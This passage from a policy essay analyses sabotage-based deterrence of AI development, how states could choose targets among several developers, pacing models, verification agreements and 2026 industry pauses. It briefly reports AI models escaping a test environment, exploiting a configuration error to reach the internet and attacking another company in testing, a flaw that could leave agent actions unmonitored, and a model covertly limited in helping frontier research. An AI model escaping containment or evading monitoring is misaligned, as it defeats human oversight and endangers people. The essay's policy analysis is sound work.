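Mazarr, who also co-wrote RAND's original commentary, doubts that either the United States or China could carry out MAIM's threat. He argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and a mistake could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

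The number of targets depends on what the deterrer wants to achieve. Destroying a country's whole AI industry could well mean hitting hundreds of sites, but delaying one training run might take a single operation. Mazarr's argument is therefore strongest against a threat to stop every project in a rival state, which several crossings there would seem to require. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They also argue that poor intelligence and the risk of escalation would come with any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

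Wildeford and Delaney objected that a state might not know who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can deter without being attributed, because a developer that expects its project to fail has less reason to start, whoever is responsible. Their argument holds for deterrence by denial. Anonymity also makes the deterrer's threat more credible, since a state that can't identify its attacker will find it hard to retaliate. Mueller notes, however, that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage, and that nobody could bomb American datacenters anonymously.

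Secrecy also makes assurance harder. If a developer doesn't know who disabled its project, it doesn't know whose demands to meet, and satisfying Washington would not protect it from Moscow. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early, limited escalations can signal that a state has crossed a line, but such a signal is hard to interpret without knowing who sent it. The deterrer could privately admit responsibility to the rival government, but it would then lose the protection from retaliation that secrecy gave it.

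The reply also addresses only who carried out the sabotage, while the objection about simultaneous crossings is about who crossed the line. A deterrer has to know who crossed before it can act, even in secret.

### The possible targets compared

Once several developers have crossed the trigger, a deterrer could threaten the leader, every project in the rival state, the least careful project, the inputs that all the projects need, or nobody.

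| Target | Credibility | Effect on relative position | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | Good if one project is clearly ahead and the deterrer can identify it | Narrows the gap only as far as the next project | Moderate, and higher if the deterrer would take the lead |
| Every project in the rival state | Low, because it needs a large campaign or pressure on the government | Very large if it succeeds | Highest |
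| The least careful project | Fair, if other states share the fear of losing control | Possibly small | Lower, if the host government is also worried |
| Shared inputs | Good for states that control supply | Hits developers with small reserves hardest, including allies | Low for export limits, high for physical attacks |
| Nobody | Needs no threat | Leaves the gap as it is | Low at first, but may rise if a state fears defeat |

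Threatening the leader makes sense when it is far ahead of the next project. Suppose two rival projects are ten and eight months ahead of the deterrer. Disabling the first would reduce the deterrer's disadvantage by only two months. If the second were one month ahead, disabling the first would reduce the disadvantage by nine months. Projects that cross the trigger at about the same time can still end up far apart, because faster research can turn a lead of a few weeks into a wide gap in ability. But the deterrer would have to identify the leader by comparing the projects' abilities, since all of them are past the trigger.

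A deterrer that threatens every project in the rival state doesn't have to choose among them, but this threat also looks the most like an attack on the state itself. Mueller thinks that American and Chinese nuclear forces do much to discourage large attacks on either country's AI infrastructure. A limited attack below some threshold would carry little risk of a nuclear response, but neither side could be sure in advance where that threshold was. A deterrer that attacked five projects one after another might cross it by the third.

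The least careful project is an attractive target because it has an obvious way to comply, which is to improve its safeguards, and it can do so without giving up its place in the race. The threat could also work like Kleiman's announced order. If the deterrer promised to act only against the project with the weakest safeguards, each developer would try to be more careful than at least one other, and all their standards might rise. But outsiders can't easily compare safeguards inside secret projects, and a company could put more effort into looking careful than into being careful. And the most dangerous project might be a careful one that is far ahead.

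A deterrer can slow many projects by restricting chips and other shared inputs, without deciding which projects have crossed. But a shortage harms developers that have kept people in charge as much as those that haven't. It raises f along with q in the earlier calculation, so it gives nobody a reason to comply unless the deterrer restores supplies to those who do. It can also hurt the deterrer's own companies if they buy from the same factories.

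The deterrer could also leave all of the projects alone. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States discourage AI-fueled conflict by making its AI sector more resilient, without disrupting its own progress. Mueller suggests that China might hold back for a different reason and let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. Espionage would then be a priority, and sabotage would be counterproductive because a disabled American project would leave nothing to copy.

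## Testing triggers that might still single out a project

If several developers automate their research at about the same time, a deterrer could look for some other difference between them. It could threaten a project that has pulled too far ahead, the project that ranks first, or one that runs too many automated researchers. It could also act earlier, when a state first concentrates enough chips, or wait for suspicious conduct such as turning inspectors away. Each trigger gives developers a reason to change their behavior, sometimes in ways the deterrer would not want.

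### A lead of a set size

A trigger based on a lead comes closest to capturing the domination that MAIM is meant to prevent, but the deterrer has to decide whom the lead is over. Suppose three American companies are ten, nine and eight months ahead of the best Chinese project, and the trigger is a six-month lead. All three companies are past the trigger if the lead is measured against the Chinese project, but none is if it is measured against the next project anywhere, because the leader is only a month ahead of its closest American rival. The trigger can therefore pick out a state quite easily, but it picks out a company only when that company has the required lead over every other project, including those in its own country.

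The size of lead that should trigger a response depends on how fast the lead grows while the deterrer is responding. If the rival has yet to automate, a deterrer that takes D months to respond and wants to act before the lead reaches M months has to set the trigger at a lead of M − (s − 1)D months, where s is again the speed-up from automation. If M is 24 and D is two, the trigger can be 20 months with a threefold speed-up but has to be six months with a tenfold one. American developers are already about six months ahead of Chinese ones.

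Rivals can estimate the lead from released models, but estimates of China's lag already range from four to eight months, and they may become less accurate. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and only four expected a public release. Participant 18, a PhD student, thought companies would keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones distilled from them. If a company was 14 months ahead but sold only models six months behind its best one, it would look eight months ahead. Some participants mentioned pressures against secrecy, such as leaks, a culture of boasting and the need to impress investors.

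A trigger based on the size of a project's lead gives the leader another reason to hide its progress. The follower also has a reason to hide its own, because looking weaker makes the leader's lead appear larger and strengthens the excuse for sabotaging the leader. A leader could cross the trigger without doing anything new if its rival lost access to chips and fell behind.

The leader can also reduce its lead by sharing models with its rivals. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes making this compulsory. Once a company used a model internally, it would have to serve it to researchers at competing companies. In the essay's example, Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has better data on scientific research. DeepMind could use Anthropic's model with its own data to build a better scientific model than Anthropic's. Anthropic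 would then gain little over its rivals from automating research, so it would spend less on it.

The essay concedes that this would probably speed up overall progress in the short term by bringing lagging companies back into the race. A company could also serve its rivals a weakened version or charge absurd prices. According to the essay, Washington would only have to verify that a model available to researchers inside a Chinese company was also available to American researchers. That is a small task if Washington knows the model exists, but the check would have to find models kept secret.

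Sharing the best research model helps a deterrer that fears domination, because no state gets far ahead. But if the deterrer fears that somebody will lose control of an AI system, five developers with that model are more dangerous than one. Sharing would also bring the developers' crossings of the automation trigger closer together.

### A rule for the leader only

A simpler rule would restrict only the developer in first place. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, proposed it in a Twitter thread, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced it on June 10 in *Quoting Jeremy Howard*. The developer with the top-ranked model would agree not to use that model for work on frontier AI, but everyone else would have access to it.

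Howard was objecting that Anthropic, the top-ranked company, was using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Earlier that day, Willison (2026) had highlighted a passage in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the passage, Anthropic had made Fable 5 less effective at helping customers develop frontier language models, and users would not see when this happened. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but it backed down after researchers protested.

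Howard doesn't want to slow AI development himself. In the thread Willison quotes, he says he would rather open up self-improvement to as many people as possible. He argued that a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should stop its own staff from using that model. A deterrer could turn this rule into a trigger for sabotage by threatening any top-ranked developer that broke it, though Howard didn't propose that.

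This trigger always singles out one developer, the one in first place, but the leader can change quickly. Google and OpenAI have overtaken each other on Epoch's index within 14 to 23 days, so if a deterrer needed two months to respond, its target might be second by the time it acted.

The frontier would still advance under Howard's rule, although he argues that it can't, "by definition". The developer in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one. It would then be the leader and have to stop, while the former leader used the new model to overtake it in turn. The leader could also keep working with its own second-best model. The rule would probably slow each developer down for part of the time.

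Rivals can see a public ranking but not which model a company's researchers use at work. A model that nobody outside the company has tested has no rank, so a developer could evade the rule by keeping its best model secret and using it freely. The rule is meant to spread access, but it would encourage this secrecy. Washington would also have little reason to accept a rule under which "everyone else" includes Chinese developers.

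### A fleet of automated researchers

Hendrycks's example of a recursion already gives a rough scale of thousands of AIs. A deterrer could make this more exact by counting the chips that run the agents and their experiments, and might set the trigger at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, for example. This trigger should remain fairly useful as the tools spread, because vendors that sell the same agent to everyone can't also give everyone the chips to run 10,000 copies of it.

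A threshold on computing power separates developers only if their supplies of chips are unequal enough. Suppose everyone's computing power doubles every seven months, the rate Lermen gives for AI laboratories. A developer with r times as many chips as its rival then reaches the threshold 7 × log₂ r months earlier. The lead is a little over two months with 1.25 times as many chips and seven months with twice as many. It doesn't depend on where the threshold is set, so a deterrer that raised the threshold would delay every crossing by the same amount and leave them just as close together.

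A country's total chip supply can be a misleading guide to the size of its largest training runs. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares an expected 14.3 million AI accelerators in the United States with 4.6 million in China. But it argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough of them for one developer to match the Americans, and suggests that it has enough for training runs of about 100,000 chips, the leading American scale. A threshold of 100,000 chips would therefore not reliably distinguish an American project from a Chinese one.

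Large datacenters are easy to find, but a foreign government can't tell from outside whether the chips are being used to serve customers or run research agents. Researchers in ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues mentioned that companies have to divide scarce computing power between customers and research. Participant 10 thought $100,000 of computing might do as much work as researchers paid $1 million. A developer that shared this view could cross the trigger overnight by moving chips from customers to research, without putting up a new building.

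A count of chips also doesn't measure how efficiently a developer uses them. In a part of Anthropic's November 2026 investor video that Willison transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers". With a fourfold multiplier, Anthropic can train the same model with 25 units of computing instead of 100. If research agents gained as much, a developer with 30,000 chips could match one with 120,000 without it and still be far below the threshold. The trigger therefore rewards efficiency. It also rewards splitting chips among several sites or subsidiaries so that no single one looks large enough to cross it.

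### An earlier limit on chips

MIRI's critique recommends setting the limit much earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of chips in datacenters. Abecassis argues that states could monitor and block these more easily than automated research. However, such a limit would prevent advanced AI development altogether and delay some of its benefits.

He and his colleagues later proposed specific limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored site.

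At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only a week to reach 10²². A developer with an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could therefore secretly complete a run that should have been monitored, but would need a long time to complete a forbidden one.

Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research because their proposed limits apply to training. Once a model can do the research, a developer can put it to work without further training, so governments would also have to control how developers use existing models, which would require more invasive inspections. The AI agents doing the research might also find better algorithms that made up for having fewer chips. Some of the margin before that point is already gone, since Claude was leading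 about a quarter of Anthropic's research by August 2026.

The earlier limit would not single out any one project if it were used as a trigger for a threat today. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each used four to five times as much training compute as the proposed ban would allow, and the leading developers are also well past the limit. It would single out a project only after every developer had stopped, because the first to start again would then be the only one over it. The proposal acknowledges that there is no political will for such a halt yet. It also predicts that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

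Even after a halt, better algorithms would weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. After four years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had once taken 81 times as much computing. To keep the same protection, governments would have to cut the 16-chip allowance to a single chip after about two and a half years. A sudden advance could be worse. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have cut the computing required about sevenfold.

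For this reason, the proposal also restricts research into better algorithms. By the proposal's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Such checks are much more intrusive than counting datacenters. Without restrictions on research, a chip limit rewards the discovery of methods that need fewer chips. The prospect of a limit would also encourage states to stockpile chips and build hidden sites before it took effect.

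### Conduct that shows intent

A deterrer could instead respond to what a developer or its government chooses to do. One possible trigger is a decision to stop requiring human approval, which the 2024 statement by an international group of scientists would already forbid. Each company makes this decision itself, so companies with identical tools could still choose differently, though competition may push them toward the same choice. Participant 12 told Field and colleagues that once people were the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

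Outsiders can see a government turn inspectors away or bury a datacenter more easily than they can see whether people still approve the work. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a rival hardens its projects against attack and refuses both transparency and negotiation, even after early escalations, other states will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions.

The early escalations are important because a first refusal is weak evidence of guilt. Suppose one project in ten has secretly ended human direction. If 90% of those projects refuse inspection, and 30% of the innocent ones also refuse to protect trade secrets, only a quarter of the projects that refuse are guilty. Now suppose the deterrer applies mild pressure, after which 80% of all guilty projects still refuse but only 5% of all innocent ones do. About 64% of the projects still refusing are then guilty. Continued refusal is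 therefore much better evidence, though more than a third of the targets would still be innocent.

A refused inspection can also serve as a trigger only if the deterrer already has a right to inspect. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI's critique calls this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to enforce a line it can't monitor, and it can't monitor this one until inspections begin. The only way out Abecassis sees is for the deterrer to threaten something not clearly connected with dangerous AI. He describes this as blackmail that states would have reason to resist.

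Hardening is also ambiguous, because the locks and guards that would stop a saboteur also stop criminals from stealing a model's weights. If a deterrer treats every security improvement as hostile, it rewards developers for staying vulnerable to criminals as well as to the deterrer. The other incentives are better, since developers would gain by accepting inspection and keeping people involved, although some might do so only for show. A government's refusal to allow inspection would probably cover all of its companies, so this trigger, like one based on a lead, would often identify a state rather than a project.

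Conduct is more useful when combined with fleet size. Suppose five developers have automated their research, three of them run fleets above the threshold, and one of those three refuses inspection. The deterrer can then ignore the small fleets and concentrate on the one large project that won't explain what its chips are doing. But if all three large fleets belong to a state that refuses every inspection, the deterrer still has three targets.

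### Whether the line has to be precise

MAIM's proponents don't think a deterrer has to settle on any of these triggers in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as shaping other states' perception of risk, which can be done through precise lines, deliberate ambiguity or continuing talks. Their main example is the American power grid. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival appears to have wanted to test the threshold.

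They also compare ambiguous lines with the word "reasonable" in law, which courts enforce without a precise definition. They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, particularly fragile. This is a good argument against very exact triggers. A company might satisfy a strict rule on human approval by having people approve decisions in name only, but it couldn't be sure that this would satisfy a rival who had only warned it to keep people meaningfully in charge.

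Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. They would start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through detailed talks about how each state would respond to particular developments. If the talks failed, they would fall back on early, limited escalations. The inspections set up in the process could later support other lines, drawn earlier and with more room for error.

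This answers most of the complaint that MAIM's trigger is imprecise, but much less of the objection about targets. In the power-grid example, nobody knows exactly how much damage would provoke a response, but a blackout is unmistakable and the victim would usually be looking for one attacker. A court deciding what was reasonable also has a particular defendant. Neither example shows what to do when five parties have done the same thing.

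Ambiguity can even make the problem worse. The developer in the earlier example gains 6 by crossing and loses 10 if the deterrer punishes it. If the line is vague but the developer thinks it has an 80% chance of being punished for crossing alone, it expects to lose 2 and holds back. If five developers cross together and the deterrer can punish only one of them, chosen at random, each faces a 16% chance of punishment and expects to gain 4.4. A more frightening line can raise the 80%, but it can't raise each developer's one-in-five chance of being the one chosen.

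Talks and mild responses help more with the problem of choosing targets. In talks, a state can name a datacenter and say what it wants changed there. A small cyberattack on one project also shows which project the deterrer objects to, and because mild responses take little effort, the deterrer may be able to apply them to all five. But if the deterrer will use the severe response against only one project, it still needs a reason to choose that project, and most of the possible reasons are the triggers compared here.

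| Trigger | Does it separate one project? | Can a rival observe it? | Does it survive the spread of tools? | What does it reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of a set size | Often a state; a company only if it has left everyone behind | Roughly, from released models | Yes, though shared tools may shrink the lead | Hiding progress and sharing models with rivals |
| Rule for the leader only | Always, but the leader may change within weeks | The ranking, but not internal use | Yes, and it spreads them further | Keeping the best model secret, or coming second |
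| Fleet above a set scale | Only if chips are unequal; twice as many gives about seven months | The sites, but not what the chips are doing | Fairly well, until efficiency improves | Efficiency, and splitting fleets among sites |
| Earlier limit on chips | Not today; only after a general halt | Large sites well, small clusters poorly | Only if it takes effect before agents speed up research on algorithms | Stockpiling, hidden sites and methods that need fewer chips |
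| Conduct | If developers choose differently; refusing inspection often picks out a state | Refusal and hardening, but not the end of human approval | Yes, because the decision isn't for sale | Accepting inspection, but also weak security and approval for show |

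## Choosing a response that needs no single target

If several developers automate their research at about the same time, states and companies can respond without finding one project to threaten. Developers could slow down together, or governments could bind all of them with one agreement. A state could also accept that its rivals will cross the trigger and prepare for what they might do next.

### Slowing down together

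Companies that agree to slow down may each expect the others to press ahead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would hold back without a government forcing them. In their mathematical model, each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from zero up to a fixed maximum speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in institutions' readiness, rises at a steady rate slower than that maximum. A disaster is possible only when the more capable of the two companies' AIs is above the threshold. It could then happen at any time, and would permanently end both companies' profits.

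A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Each company can race at top speed or pace itself by staying level with the safety threshold, which moves at a fraction g of top speed. A company that paces itself while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α in yearly profit growth. If both pace themselves, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss.

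Suppose α is 40% a year, β is 30% and g is one half. Slowing down together then lowers each company's profit growth by 5 percentage points a year, while slowing down alone lowers it by 20. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is past the threshold. If that risk is below 5% a year, both companies race. If it is above 20%, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. Between 5% and 20%, each company does what it expects the other to do, so they could both race or both slow down, like the children in Kleiman's classroom.

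Pacing holds because each company threatens to speed up if the other does. Nobody has to sabotage anything or choose a target. The threat also isn't diluted the way a single act of sabotage is, because a company that resumes racing hurts every competitor at once. But it also hurts competitors that kept to the arrangement, and a model with two companies can't show whether five could sustain that arrangement.

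In the basic model, each company can see how capable the other's AI is. Real companies often use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag. Each company then knows its own current progress but sees its rival's only after the lag. A company that breaks the arrangement can race unseen for that long. By the time its rival notices, it is ahead by (1 − g) times the lag, and the rival can never catch up because both have the same top speed. A longer lag makes breaking the arrangement more attractive because it increases this permanent lead.

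With the rates above, and with companies discounting future profits at 20% a year, the model's formulas give these limits.

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Longest lag at which level rivals can keep pacing | Largest lead at which a leader will wait, with no lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | None: both race | None: both race |
| 6% | 5 months | 3 months |
| 8% | 16 months | 8 months |
| 10% | 28 months | 14 months |

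A deterrer finds it hard to choose a target among near-equal companies, but those companies find it easier to slow down together in this model, as the last column shows. The leader holds back while the follower races to catch up, so the leader loses little by waiting if the follower is close. On these invented numbers, a leader would wait for a rival six to eight months behind, roughly China's lag today, only if the yearly risk were at least 7–8%, but it would wait for a rival three weeks behind at a risk barely above 5%.

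However, even tied companies race if they face a low risk, or if their AI is already so far past the threshold that safety research would take too long to catch up.

Automated research would make hidden progress a much bigger problem than the model suggests, because the model keeps the top speed fixed. With g at one half, a company that races in secret for six months gains a three-month lead. If automation let it move ten times as fast while the safety threshold rose no faster, the same six months would give it a lead equal to almost five years of progress at the old top speed. On the other hand, the version of the model with a lag counts only released models as dangerous, although OpenAI's models attacked another company during testing in July. A company that took the risks from unreleased models seriously would have less to gain from racing in secret.

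Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by letting an evaluator such as METR work inside them. This would shorten the lag, so companies could sustain pacing under a wider range of conditions.

### An agreement that inspectors can check

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI would replace voluntary pacing with limits on training and on research into better algorithms. Developers could still run existing AI systems and train small new ones without approval. Since the limits would apply to everyone, governments wouldn't need to know who automated their research first.

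To check compliance with the agreement, governments would first find the chips that already exist. Intelligence agencies and police would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use and tips from whistleblowers, and inspectors could visit suspected sites. Governments would also track new chips from the few factories that make them. At monitored datacenters, inspectors would determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continual physical access at first, but the coalition would work on tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips so that fewer inspections were needed.

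The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. Each could gather its own intelligence on the other, so neither would have to rely on an international body it distrusted.

The proposal still allows for threats. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once they understand the risks, and would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure. If that failed, the coalition could impose economic sanctions, and they believe it would be strong enough to suppress dangerous AI development outside it. After a general halt, these threats would also be easier to direct at a specific target than MAIM's. Inspections would let a developer prove that it had complied, which would help with assurance.

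Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspectors could leak sensitive information, and that the halt would hurt industry and financial markets. They also see some risk that authoritarian governments would abuse the agreement's powers, though less risk than on the current path. But they think an American halt without China would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

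Developers are less confident that such a halt could be verified. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because leading AI projects need thousands of expensive, specialized chips, but Anthropic says that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use general-purpose inputs. Inspectors inside a datacenter could partly address this objection, but only at sites they knew about. Anthropic also notes that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build, and doubts there will be that much time for AI.

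### Preparing for rivals that have crossed

Frelinger and Mueller at RAND propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy that doesn't require anyone to stop. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each state may believe that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would reduce that advantage by making the American AI sector harder to disrupt and by developing ways to counter the military capabilities that rivals gain from AI.

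The strategy borrows from developments that stabilized the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack means to survive it with enough forces left to respond. Missile submarines, for example, gave each superpower forces that a surprise attack was unlikely to destroy, which reduced the reward for striking first. Under the same approach to AI, a rival could automate its research and still gain little by attacking.

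Frelinger and Mueller focus on what a rival could do with its AI, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. What a rival could do doesn't depend on when it crossed the trigger or how many others crossed with it. The United States could start building defenses now, without a treaty, and would need much the same ones whether one rival crossed or five. In July 2026, RAND researchers made the related argument that the ability to withstand AI incidents could itself be a strategic advantage.

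However, defenses take time to build, and even a short gap between crossings could leave a rival far ahead if automation made its research much faster. Rideout is therefore most promising when crossings are close together and automation speeds up research only moderately. It also offers little protection against a company that loses control of its own AI.

Rideout also conflicts with MAIM, since a state that relied on the threat of sabotage could take a rival's defenses as a sign of hostility. If both the United States and China made their AI sectors resilient, neither could easily carry out MAIM's threat against the other.

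### What companies and governments did in 2026

In June, Anthropic called for an option to slow or temporarily pause the development of leading AI models. It expected to use this option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic noted that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company led.

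Employees of several companies made a similar request in July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing their companies as possibly close to automating AI research. It had 1,171 signatories in one version and later more than 1,300. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

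OpenAI did pause some of its training, but for its own security reasons. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused work on its leading models in August after an unreleased one escaped its test environment. In September, another model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training again for 11 days, until October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found.

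Outsiders checked only part of OpenAI's security. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

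On November 30, Anthropic announced its own delay, putting off the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen the model's safeguards. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that Anthropic was continuing smaller-scale research, which would make up for some of the lost time. Six weeks is less than a quarter of a six-month lead over China, but two to three times as long as OpenAI and Google have recently needed to overtake each other. The delay could therefore put Anthropic behind other American companies without letting a Chinese one catch up.

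Companies have also asked for rules that would bind their competitors. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. Later that month, leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, reported that Congress had passed no new law by the end of November. Anthropic's Amodei was calling for legislation by then, and OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

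One of Amodei's suggestions is to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. A 90-day wait would lengthen a one-year generation by about a quarter, but if automated research cut a generation to one month, the same wait would stretch it to about four. The rule would therefore burden developers fairly little today but severely slow recursive improvement, and regulators could apply it to everyone without working out who was ahead. A company might still avoid part of the delay by using the older model for research during the wait.

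Governments have moved more slowly. In September, the White House and China's State Council announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that Washington's uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

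Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military action that uses AI. He also said that American laboratories needed to maintain their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Maintaining that lead conflicts with pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader has to let the follower catch up. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

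| Step in 2026 | Unilateral or joint? | Verified? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer to slow down (June) | Unilateral, but conditional on others joining | Would require verification |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter (July) | Joint, by employees of several companies | Asks for the tools to verify a slowdown |
| OpenAI's pauses (August and September) | Unilateral | Rests on OpenAI's own account |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September) | Joint | Sets no limits to verify |
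| White House accord (September) | Joint and voluntary | Relies on companies to police themselves |
| Anthropic's training delay (November) | Unilateral | Rests on Anthropic's own account |

### Whether restraint can last without force

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes MAIM, argues that states will not keep to restraint for long unless someone threatens force. On that view, any of these steps is unlikely to hold. A state gains most from cheating when everyone else has stopped, and each state knows that the others face the same temptation. Anthropic, which favors a coordinated pause, concedes much of this when it writes that whoever continues "could inherit the lead".

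The events of 2026 don't refute the case for MAIM, because the pauses were short and each company chose its own terms. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and Trump's opposition as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. But companies did stop work without any threat of sabotage, because they were worried about their own models. Defenders of MAIM would have to explain why such worries could never sustain a longer pause, even if rivals could check on one another.

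Fudenberg and Koh show that they could, at least in theory, if the risk is high enough and the lag short enough. Threatening force also brings back the problem of choosing a target when several developers have crossed the trigger. An agreement like MIRI's reduces that problem by stopping everyone first and threatening only those who continue. Under MAIM, the threat comes first and is supposed to persuade states to accept inspections. The two camps therefore disagree more about whether the threat or the agreement has to come first than about whether restraint needs some enforcement.

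Trump's opposition is a more immediate obstacle. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good", though with some bad elements to manage, and said the United States would not allow "anything to control or stifle" it. In the pacing model, players who believe the risk is low race even when they are tied and can see each other's progress perfectly, so better verification would not change the mind of a government that believes this.

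Others object to the particular rules or to the companies proposing them. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories could absorb its costs more easily than start-ups. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi criticizes Anthropic for competing at the frontier. Anthropic argues that doing so can spread responsible practices to its rivals. thezvi replies that it also encourages those rivals to race toward superintelligence, and that Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

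Of the three responses, Rideout fits most easily with the American government's position, since it requires neither a slower pace nor China's consent. A government that chose only Rideout would still have to trust its own companies to keep control of their AI, and many of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work at those companies.
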